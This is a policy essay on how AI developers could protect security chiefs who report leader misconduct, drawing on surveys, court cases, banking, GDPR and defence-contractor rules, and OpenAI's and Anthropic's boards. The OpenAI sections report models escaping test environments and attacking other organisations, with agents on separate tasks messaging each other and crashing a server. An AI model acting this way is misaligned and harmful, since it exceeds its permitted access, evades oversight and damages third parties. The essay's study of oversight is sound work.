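Reporting breaks even when the chance of dismissal is one in six, or about 17 per cent. Halving the original 80 per cent chance would leave the expected cost of reporting at $2.4 million, still too high to change the decision. A company that left dismissal with the chief executive would instead need to raise the chance of discovery from 10 per cent to more than 48 per cent, or the penalty to more than $48 million. If the board approves whatever a founder proposes, the chance of dismissal stays near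 80 per cent.

Varying the example shows how the other levers can undo the reform or replace it.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive can dismiss her | $4.8m | $1.0m | Silence |
| Dismissal needs the board | $0.6m | $1.0m | Reporting |
| Chief executive can dismiss her, but her contract then pays her $5m | $0.8m | $1.0m | Reporting |
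| Dismissal needs the board, but the chief executive decides $2m of her future shares | $2.0m | $1.0m | Silence |
| Dismissal needs the board, but she already owns $4m of shares that would lose a quarter of their value in a scandal | $1.6m | $1.1m | Silence |

In the fourth case, if the head of security reports and keeps her job, there is an 80 per cent chance that the chief executive withholds her shares, which adds about $1.4 million to the cost of reporting. The last case assumes that a report always becomes public and causes a scandal, costing her $1 million. If she stays silent, she loses the same amount only if someone discovers the breach later, a 10 per cent risk. Companies give staff shares so that they will care about the company's value, but here the shares make her more reluctant to expose its leader. A report that the directors could handle in private would cost her less, but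 they could also suppress it more easily.

The formula leaves out conscience and loyalty. A head of security who would give up more than $3.8 million to avoid living with the secret will report even in the first case. Loyalty often discourages reporting, particularly if the chief executive gave her the job. A leader who controls the appointment can choose someone loyal who has few qualms about staying silent, so moving the power of dismissal to the board may do little to make that person report.

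She may also have other options, such as confronting the chief executive privately or resigning without giving a reason. If she resigns, the chief executive picks her successor. Resigning is the worst choice on these figures because she is certain to lose her job, but someone with another offer may find it the easiest.

### Whom security chiefs report to

The most detailed recent figures on reporting lines come from a survey of 662 CISOs across industries, conducted between April and November 2025 by IANS, a security advisory firm, and Artico Search. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) reports that 64 per cent worked under the head of IT or another technology leader, and 36 per cent under business leaders such as the chief executive, the general counsel or the chief risk officer. CSO Online's breakdown of the same survey puts 11 per cent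 under the chief executive, and 5 per cent each under the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the legal team. It gives no separate figure for CISOs who report mainly to the board.

Sweeney reports in *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports* that CISOs with executive titles are twice as likely to report outside IT as those at vice-president level, and three times as likely as directors. The share of CISOs at large companies with executive titles rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025. But a more senior title does not protect a head of security from the chief executive she works under, and it may give her more to lose if she is dismissed.

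Nearly seven in ten of the CISOs in Hildreth's account were open to changing jobs within a year. A security chief who expects to leave anyway has less to lose from being dismissed and should find it easier to speak up. But she will also want a good reference, which gives her a reason not to antagonize the company's leaders.

The software company Splunk found that 34 per cent of CISOs in financial services and 84 per cent in healthcare reported to the chief executive, whereas IANS and Artico found 11 per cent across industries. Gaps that large suggest that the two surveys reached different kinds of company or asked different questions. CISOs do not seem to report to the board normally, but the surveys differ too much to establish how many report to the chief executive. Frontier developers are also too few to show up in any cross-industry sample.

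The research firm Forrester claims in *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* that CISOs who report to the chief executive run better security programmes. That may be true without the reporting line causing it, since a chief executive who cares about security is likely both to promote the CISO and to fund the work. A better programme, or even a lower breach rate at companies with more independent security chiefs, would mostly be evidence about protection from outsiders, not from the chief executive.

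### Warnings at OpenAI

Accounts from OpenAI show that warning a company's leaders about security is not enough. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people familiar with the matter say staff took their concerns to the company's leaders and board, starting before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recording device did not surprise them.

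They were worried about how OpenAI stored its code and research documentation, according to a fuller text of the story in AsiaOne. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a messaging service.

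OpenAI disputes part of this picture. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, and that it has restricted access to sensitive research. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said the company's recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". Those actions show that the company responded in 2026, but it could still have been slow before then. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense race.

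In emails seen by New York Times reporters, two employees gave top executives a narrower warning, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

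These employees spoke up, so fear of dismissal cannot be the main explanation for what went wrong. They were arguing about priorities, which executives are entitled to set, and had not caught a leader breaking a rule. They also had no power over release dates or engineers' time. According to Reuters, the board heard the concerns too. A head of security with a guaranteed hearing before the board might have done no better without her own budget or the authority to stop a test.

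### Personal liability

Even when a company leader controls the head of security's job, the law can make it riskier for the head to stay silent. The clearest American example is the case of Joe Sullivan. Uber hired him as chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company over a 2014 data breach. Judge Margaret McKeown set out the facts in the appeals court's opinion, which Sullivan's lawyers reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

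In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's data in much the same way as in the earlier breach and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan's team tracked them down and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement presented the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell the general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

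The breach stayed secret until Uber changed its chief executive in 2017. Sullivan told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach. A head of security who keeps a leader's secret runs the risk that the leader's successor will expose it, since the successor can gain by doing so.

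A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026). Sullivan had argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeals court did not need to settle that, because an officer can also be guilty if he deliberately causes the company to break its own duty to disclose.

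Sullivan ran the cover-up himself rather than being intimidated into it. His case shows that a security chief can face prison for concealment, but both of his crimes apply only in narrow circumstances. Obstruction required a pending federal proceeding that he knew about, and misprision required a completed felony. If a chief executive secretly made a model loyal to himself, he might commit no felony, and there might be no agency investigating. A head of security who kept quiet would then risk neither charge. The expected penalty of $1 million in the worked example could fall close to zero, and even a 10 per cent chance of dismissal for speaking up would make silence the cheaper choice.

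Liability can also discourage candour. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, describe sweeping allegations of fraud and poor controls, which concerned the company's public statements about its security and its disclosures after hackers compromised its Orion software in 2020. A judge narrowed the case in 2024. Morrison Foerster points out in *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* that the remaining claims centred on a security statement that Brown had not drafted and that the company had published for its customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public.

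The parties reached a provisional settlement in July 2025. On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the case for good, "in the exercise of its discretion", and added in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the joint filing does not explain what had changed. Security chiefs therefore do not know whether the SEC would bring a similar case against one of them.

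Industry leaders had feared that the SEC would use honest internal assessments against the people who wrote them, and that CISOs would stop documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The worry is reasonable, although the industry had an obvious interest in raising it, because later chief executives, auditors and prosecutors rely on written findings to learn what a security chief knew. If fear of liability led the head in the worked example to write less down, and this halved the chance of discovery to 5 per cent, her expected penalty for silence would fall to $0.5 million. Reporting would still cost her $0.6 million, so she would keep quiet even though only the board could dismiss her.

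## Security heads who report to the board

In the worked example, the head of security had less to lose by reporting the chief executive once he needed the board's consent to dismiss her, as long as the directors did not approve whatever he proposed. Companies can create this protection through dual reporting, where an officer answers to management for daily work and to the board to preserve her independence. An executive still decides how soon she should replace old laptops or open a secure office, but the directors hear her findings and decide whether she keeps her job.

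### A private line to the directors

In the fullest version of the arrangement, the head of security regularly meets a committee of directors with no executives in the room. These meetings work best on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter. If she has to request a meeting, the chief executive can infer that she has found something. At a routine meeting, she can report even his own misconduct, such as ordering an unauthorized copy of the model, without the timing alerting him.

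A written right of access lets the security head call directors or send them documents between board meetings without going through the chief executive's office or the company's lawyers. Without that right, she could still contact them, but an executive could discipline her for going over his head, and directors who had never agreed to take such calls might refer her back to management.

The board has to approve the security head's appointment, pay and removal before the decision takes effect. Directors who learn of a dismissal afterwards can reverse it only by reinstating someone who has already lost access to the logs. They also need to hear from her before they vote, because otherwise their only account of her performance will come from the chief executive.

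Control of the budget is harder to transfer to the board. Directors can approve an annual sum, but a chief executive who wants to weaken the security department can still freeze its hiring or move its engineers to a product team partway through the year. The board would also have to approve cuts made during the year, and it would need cost estimates from both the head of security and the finance chief.

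### Three legal models

The law already requires parts of this arrangement in some regulated industries. New York's *Cybersecurity governance* rule (23 NYCRR 500.4) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies that need a state licence to each designate a chief information security officer (CISO), who must report in writing to the senior governing body, normally the board, at least once a year. The CISO may work for an affiliate or an outside contractor, in which case the company could remove a troublesome one by ending a contract.

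An annual report is too slow for most breaches, and in November 2023 the state added a duty to report material cybersecurity issues. But according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the CISO can report these issues to either the governing body or an executive. An urgent warning about the chief executive could therefore go only to an executive without anyone breaking the rule.

While New York was drafting the changes, SIFMA and BPI (2023), trade associations for securities firms and banks, objected that the changes would blur the line between the board's oversight and management's daily responsibilities. The objection is fair if directors start choosing firewalls, but it is a weak argument against letting them decide who holds a few posts that exist to check management. Bank boards in the United States already make such decisions.

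The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, sets guidelines for large American banks in Appendix D to Part 30 of the federal banking rules. Under the OCC (2023) text, a chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee approves any decision to appoint or remove that executive and approves the executive's pay each year. The board's audit committee gives the chief auditor similar protection, although the chief executive may oversee the auditor's administrative work, which is a form of dual reporting.

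Under the guidelines, risk staff should take a serious dispute with a business unit to both the chief executive and the board. If the dispute is with the chief executive, they should take it to the board or its risk committee, where they should also report "significant instances where the Chief Executive Officer is not adhering to" the bank's risk rules. A clause like this would make such reporting part of a security head's job, so a chief executive could not easily call it disloyalty. It would also make silence riskier for the security head, since whoever found the breach later could show that she had neglected a written duty.

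These protections cover the risk chief and the auditor, but not automatically a bank's CISO. An AI developer that applied the same clauses to its head of security would probably have to move the role out of the IT department, because the guidelines bar executives of a "front line unit" from overseeing the risk staff, and these units include those that provide technology services. Most CISOs in the IANS and Artico survey worked under a technology leader.

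The bank model may soon cover far fewer banks. In December 2025 the regulator proposed raising the threshold for the guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which OCC (2025) described as a way to reduce regulatory burden. According to a legal update on Mondaq, this would reduce the number of banking organisations covered from 31 to five. The text current on 24 August 2026 still had the $50 billion threshold. The OCC had removed reputation from the list of risks a bank must manage, but had not changed the clauses on the risk chief and the auditor.

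The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the data protection officer, who checks how an organisation handles personal data. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the "highest management level", which could mean a chief executive at least as easily as a board. The ban on dismissal also depends on the employer's motive, so an employer can cite a reorganisation and leave the officer to prove the real reason in court after losing the job. Under the bank model, the directors can ask for the reason before anyone leaves.

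| | New York: CISO | US bank guidelines: chief risk executive | GDPR: data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | Board, in writing, at least yearly | Chief executive and board | Highest management level |
| Urgent warnings | Board or an executive | Board, at any time | Highest management level |
| Appointment | Company | Board or its risk committee approves | Company |
| Removal | No special protection | Board or its risk committee approves | Not for doing the job |
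| Pay | No special protection | Board or its risk committee approves | No penalty for doing the job |
| Resources | Board confirms that management provides enough | Risk unit maintains the staff it needs | Company must provide what the job needs |
| Chief executive's own breaches | No specific duty | Duty to tell the board | No specific duty |

None of the three requires private meetings or has the board set the budget, but a developer could still borrow from them. The bank clauses would protect the head of security's job, and the European ban on instructions would bar an executive from telling her which logs to leave out of an investigation.

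### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. The committee was led by directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who was also OpenAI's chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also had seats, including Matt Knight, then head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Knight had regular contact with directors, but at committee meetings he would have had to raise any concern about Altman's conduct in front of Altman.

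Altman was still on the committee when Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined it and the board that summer, according to OpenAI. In September the board adopted a written resolution setting out the committee's authority. Altman left the committee during 2024, and by November 2025 it had four members, all directors, with Kolter as chair, according to Fortune (2025). The head of security was no longer a member either. The directors could now discuss Altman without him present, but they no longer had a regular occasion to hear from the head of security, the person most likely to know what Altman had done.

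OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the committee's powers outside backing. The company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the original nonprofit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object, subject to the terms of his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

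Under those terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

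Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role". Fortune reports that Kolter thinks the agreements largely confirm the authority the committee already had.

The committee has used that authority. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He also said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, considers this encouraging but notes that the dates and reasons remain secret.

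The committee's power to halt a release does not stop a chief executive from copying a model or using it inside the company without safeguards. Its wider power to require "mitigation measures" is more promising, because the committee could presumably use it to demand two-person approval for any copy of the weights, with no exception for executives. But the committee's written remit covers safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

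The memorandum also does little to ensure that the committee hears about a leader's misconduct. One clause lets the committee's chair attend the company's board meetings and entitles the chair to the information that the company's directors receive, but not to anything management withholds from them. A more useful clause requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research access and other support it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable. The committee could use this clause to ask for a few security investigators of its own.

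The memorandum contains no clause on who appoints, pays or dismisses the head of security. It requires the company to have a pay committee of independent directors but does not specify whose pay that committee sets. Under the bank guidelines, by contrast, a risk committee can stop the chief executive from dismissing the officer who keeps it informed, though its members may know less about the product than Kolter does.

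Another weakness is the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. In the autumn of 2025, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Bonta's memorandum and the agreement with Delaware's attorney general, described in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), both required a second such director within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises the US government's AI testing centre. He joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

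His appointment satisfies the Delaware version. The California version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which on a strict reading means someone who already held a seat in 2025. The other three members Fortune counted, including the retired general Paul Nakasone, sat on both boards. If none of them has left, they still form a majority of the committee. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

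### Anthropic's trust and its founders

On paper, Anthropic's directors are better placed to outvote their chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1 per cent vote decides the other three, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). One of the trust's four seats carries additional approval requirements, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. If that approval rests with anyone close to the founders, the trust fully controls only three seats.

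Suppose the board had to approve the dismissal of Anthropic's head of security, the three founder-elected directors always sided with the chief executive, and each of the trust's four directors had a 95 per cent chance of resisting him. These figures are invented. He would need only one of the four, and the chance that all four resist is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. The chance of dismissal is therefore about 19 per cent, slightly above the one in six at which reporting stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. She would still be better off keeping quiet, even with an independent majority of one on the board.

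A recusal rule, which requires people to withdraw from decisions in which they have an interest, would help the security head much more than slightly tougher directors would. Suppose the chief executive and the president, who are siblings, hold two of the three founder-elected seats and both withdraw from the vote. Five directors remain, and the chief executive now needs two of the trust's four directors to vote with his one remaining ally. The chance of that is about 1.4 per cent if the four decide independently. If they all rely on the same misleading briefing, they will all make the same mistake, and recusal will not protect her.

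The directors' reliability depends partly on who chooses the trustees. The founders helped to select the first ones, which Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust now appoints its own members, and according to Anthropic it chose Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. For protecting a head of security, though, governance experience may well be more useful than AI safety experience.

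Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps to oversee the safety and security of its models. That committee would be well suited to meet privately with the head of security. But under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If an assessment listed the chief executive's own access to the weights as a danger, he would be one of the two people deciding whether that assessment was adequate.

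Sharma explains that the board and the trust must both approve in one situation, when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other companies' AI already poses. This requirement does limit a competitive race, but it does not concern misconduct by a leader. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the filing for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

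Stock-exchange rules do little more to protect a security chief's independence. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from needing a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. Anthropic need not use these exemptions, but Nasdaq would not require it to have independent directors set its security chief's pay.

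Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce them separately. If all of them chose to overlook a breach, an outside investor or group could sue only if it had held at least 10 per cent of a defined class of votes for a year, and it would have to keep that stake throughout the case.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta and Microsoft develop AI within much larger businesses, so the directors who might hear from a head of security also supervise advertising, cloud computing and other operations. At Meta and Musk's xAI, the chief executive controls the votes that elect the directors, so they could protect a head of security from him only until he replaced them. No shareholder has that control at Microsoft, so an ordinary reporting line to its board would give a head of security more protection.

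### What part-time directors get to hear

Directors can act only on what they are told, and the escape of OpenAI's models in 2026 suggests that much may not reach them. Not For Private Gain has used OpenAI's disclosures and press reports to reconstruct the events that ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May, staff noticed AI agents on separate tasks exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop the activity. After agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

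It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures. They could have gone unreported without any executive hiding them, because staff who did not see why the messages mattered had no reason to report them to directors. A head of security who could speak privately to the committee would have helped only if her own staff had recognised the danger.

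The committee also seems to have little capacity to investigate on its own. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit committee's power to overrule the company on safety.

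Even basic facts about the company can be hard to establish from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. The directors can ask which account is right, but without their own staff they would have to ask the managers responsible for the change. The committee does receive some unsolicited warnings. Three safety researchers wrote to it in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), but only after OpenAI had dismissed them, when they had less to lose.

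### The board that lost

OpenAI's history is the best argument against relying on directors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

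The directors had all the legal power they needed, but they could not order employees to stay, and the company was worth very little without the people who were loyal to Altman. A head of security who watched that week might reasonably conclude that she could rely on the directors' promise to protect her only to the extent that they were likely to win the next fight.

A board too weak to remove a founding chief executive may still be strong enough to stop him from dismissing the head of security, which is much easier. Hundreds of engineers may threaten to resign over the loss of a popular chief executive, but few would do so because the head of security kept her job.

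When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in 2023, they said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave employees almost no evidence. A head of security can give directors dated, specific access records, which are much harder to dismiss as a quarrel among directors. Such records probably would not have changed the outcome in 2023, because the dispute was about trust rather than a security breach, but they could settle a dispute about copied model weights.

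Security heads should have a reporting line to the board even where the board is weak, mainly because a weak board can be strengthened later. Since 2023 OpenAI has replaced most of its directors, taken the chief executive off its safety committee and added two nonprofit directors who have no seat on the company's board. Without the reporting line, however, even excellent directors will not learn of a breach and so cannot act on it.

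OpenAI reformed its governance slowly and partly under outside pressure. The board that took over after the crisis first put Altman on the safety committee, and two attorneys general later had to insist on directors who did not also serve the company. A head of security who reported the chief executive for a breach during those months would have depended on a board that was still being reformed, while the chief executive continued to run the company.

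Board reporting also depends on the directors not being the wrongdoers. At Hewlett-Packard, the board's chair ordered the spying. A security chief whose only protected reporting line was to the board would have had nobody else inside the company to tell.

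## Security heads who answer to a government or an outside monitor

If the directors are the wrongdoers, the head of security needs someone outside the company to tell, ideally someone who can also protect her job. American defence contractors with foreign owners have had such an arrangement for decades. Their security officers are ordinary employees, but they have a written duty to report breaches to the government, and management can't remove them without an outsider's consent.

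### Foreign-owned defence contractors

A foreign firm that buys an American maker of military radar could normally choose the company's directors and, through them, everyone who guards its files. To prevent this, section 117.11 of the federal contractor rules (eCFR) makes the company's clearance for classified work depend on limits to the owner's power. A company that won't agree to limits can no longer bid for new classified contracts.

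The limits grow with the owner's control. If the owner has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution that shuts it out of classified material may be enough. An owner that controls the company can keep a minority of board seats under a special security agreement. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises these arrangements for the Pentagon. Its guide *Mitigation Agreements* describes the usual board under a special security agreement as having three outside directors and one or two executives, all US citizens with clearances, plus one or two investor representatives without clearances. Under a proxy agreement, which is stricter, the owner hands its votes to at least three cleared US citizens, who join the board and choose the other directors.

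The agency's template, DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, divides control over each post among the owner, the proxy holders, the company and the agency.

| Post | Who chooses | Who can refuse | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proxy holders | Owner | DCSA | Owner, for gross negligence or wilful misconduct; owner with DCSA's approval, for breaking the agreement |
| Later proxy holders | Remaining proxy holders | DCSA; owner, though a third veto in a row needs an appeal to DCSA | Same as above |
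| Other directors | Proxy holders | Nobody | Proxy holders |
| Facility security officer | Company | Chair of the security committee | Company, with the chair's consent |

A proxy holder must have had no earlier job, contract or financial tie with the company or its owner. The proxy holders negotiate their pay with the owner, and nobody can change it while they serve, so the owner can't offer a raise in return for a favour. This resembles the fixed wage in Tirole's model of a supervisor who can be bribed. The owner can still veto a merger, a bankruptcy or a sale of the business, and the proxy holders must protect the owner's legitimate economic interests.

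The company must also set up a Government Security Committee, made up of the proxy holders and any cleared executives on the board. A proxy holder chairs it. The facility security officer, who handles the classified part of a security head's job, is the committee's principal adviser and works under its authority. Management must notify the chair and get the chair's consent before removing the officer.

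These arrangements also require reports to the government. A proxy holder must immediately tell DCSA if the owner tries to influence them in a way the agreement forbids. Committee members and the security officer must make sure the agency learns of any known breach or attempted breach by the company's directors, officers or employees. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* names the agency's representative for the company as the person to tell. Once a year, the chief executive and the committee's chair jointly file a report that covers every act of non-compliance and every change in management, with the reasons, so a chief executive who forces out a colleague has to explain it to the government in writing.

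These measures are aimed at the owner and work less well against the chief executive. If he is a cleared director, he sits on the committee that the security officer advises, and he co-signs the annual report. Her duty to inform the agency still covers his conduct, and she can tell its representative things she would hesitate to raise at a meeting he attends.

The scheme's record is mixed. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Defense Industrial Security* (1990) that Pentagon officials knew of no leak under a special security agreement, although the Pentagon had approved waivers that made leaks more likely. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) covered 14 companies and found that the agreements at most of them still left some risk of foreign control or unauthorised access. The trustees had clearances, legal powers and protected jobs, but GAO found that most thought they had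 only a limited oversight role and did not actively check whether anyone followed the security policies. Some also appeared to have conflicts of interest.

The Pentagon later tried to make outside directors and proxy holders more active. In the white paper *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, announced that it would normally reject anyone already on more than three other boards and would withdraw its approval from directors who weren't doing the job. It also warned that these boards "must be prepared to serve multiple masters", since a board made up only of security experts might follow the agreement exactly and ruin the business. Company lawyers have the opposite complaint. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, Brower and Capito (2025) describe how hard it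 is to remove a "problematic" outside director, who may complain to the government about improper control. The government presumably wants these directors to be hard to remove.

The security officer's protection depends heavily on one person, the chair. In the earlier worked example, a head of security gained by reporting the chief executive only if her chance of dismissal was below one in six. Suppose, again with invented figures, that her chance of dismissal is 5 per cent under an independent chair and 80 per cent under one who has become management's friend. If she can't tell which kind she has, she gains by reporting only if the chance of a friendly chair is below about 16 per cent. GAO saw apparent conflicts among only some trustees, but a passive chair who signs whatever management sends would be just as bad for her.

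### TikTok's US data arrangement

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investment in American businesses whether or not they do classified work. It can clear a deal on conditions, which commonly include a security officer whom the government approves and a third-party monitor whom the company pays but who reports to the government. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking the conditions of a deal. The company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had reported some of the incidents late.

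TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the most elaborate version. In 2022 it set up a separate unit, TikTok US Data Security, to hold American users' data on servers run by the software company Oracle. Under TikTok's draft agreement with CFIUS, the government would approve the unit's directors, who would answer to CFIUS rather than ByteDance. Oracle would inspect the app's source code, and an outside monitor and auditors would check on all the parties. The government could order the app's American service to stop if TikTok broke certain terms. TikTok said it had spent about $2 billion on the project.

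The government never signed. Officials told the courts that they didn't trust ByteDance to comply in good faith and doubted that they could detect cheating. Oracle estimated that it would take three years to review the source code, which had some two billion lines, and TikTok's engineers would have kept changing it in the meantime. Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump postponed enforcement several times, and a joint venture with a majority of American directors took over the US business in January 2026. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent.

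The government gave up on monitoring TikTok's owner, which it distrusted, and changed the owner. That suggests monitors work best at companies where most people are willing to comply and the monitor is there to catch the exceptions. Most AI developers are probably like this most of the time. Inspecting their product would be even harder than inspecting TikTok's, because nobody can read a model's weights line by line as an engineer reads code. A monitor would do better to check who had access to the weights and training systems, what they changed, and who approved the changes.

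### What the weapons laboratories told Washington

Both schemes rely on the government body being competent. The Department of Energy often wasn't competent in overseeing security at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Universities and companies run these sites for the department, so it oversees their security staff from outside.

In March 1999, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate allegations of lax security at the Energy Department's laboratories. A panel led by former senator Warren Rudman conducted interviews at five laboratories and plants. According to the foreword of its report, the department had for two decades "embodied science at its best and security of secrets at its worst." A House subcommittee had already begun work on the problem in 1981.

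Rudman's panel blamed the department's structure as much as anyone's carelessness. Overlapping headquarters and field offices shared authority over security, so it was hard to find who was responsible when something went wrong, and orders from the top could be lost among the offices that were supposed to carry them out. Earlier reforms had failed, and officials were resisting the latest ones "even in the face of great political pressure", in the words of the Arms Control Association, which printed the report. The panel's central recommendation was to move the weapons work to a semi-autonomous agency, and Congress created one, the National Nuclear Security Administration, later that year.

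Some people drew a nearly opposite conclusion from the same laboratories. They argued that each laboratory's director should have full responsibility for security and the money to pay for it, because a director who controls neither can blame someone else for a leak. This is a good argument where the danger is neglect, but the arrangement doesn't protect against a director who is himself the threat.

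The new agency's worst embarrassment came on 28 July 2012 at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores weapons-grade uranium. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through three fences (POGO, *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds*). Guards heard them hammering on the wall of the storage building and assumed they were maintenance workers (Security Magazine, *Audit Finds Multiple Security Lapses at Y-12 Nuclear Facility*). The Energy Department's internal watchdog described failures to maintain critical equipment and "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Inquiry into the Security Breach*, 2012).

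Federal and contractor managers both knew about the broken equipment and the substantial backlog of repairs. The agency had also told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, had cut patrols and announced plans to eliminate 70 security posts.

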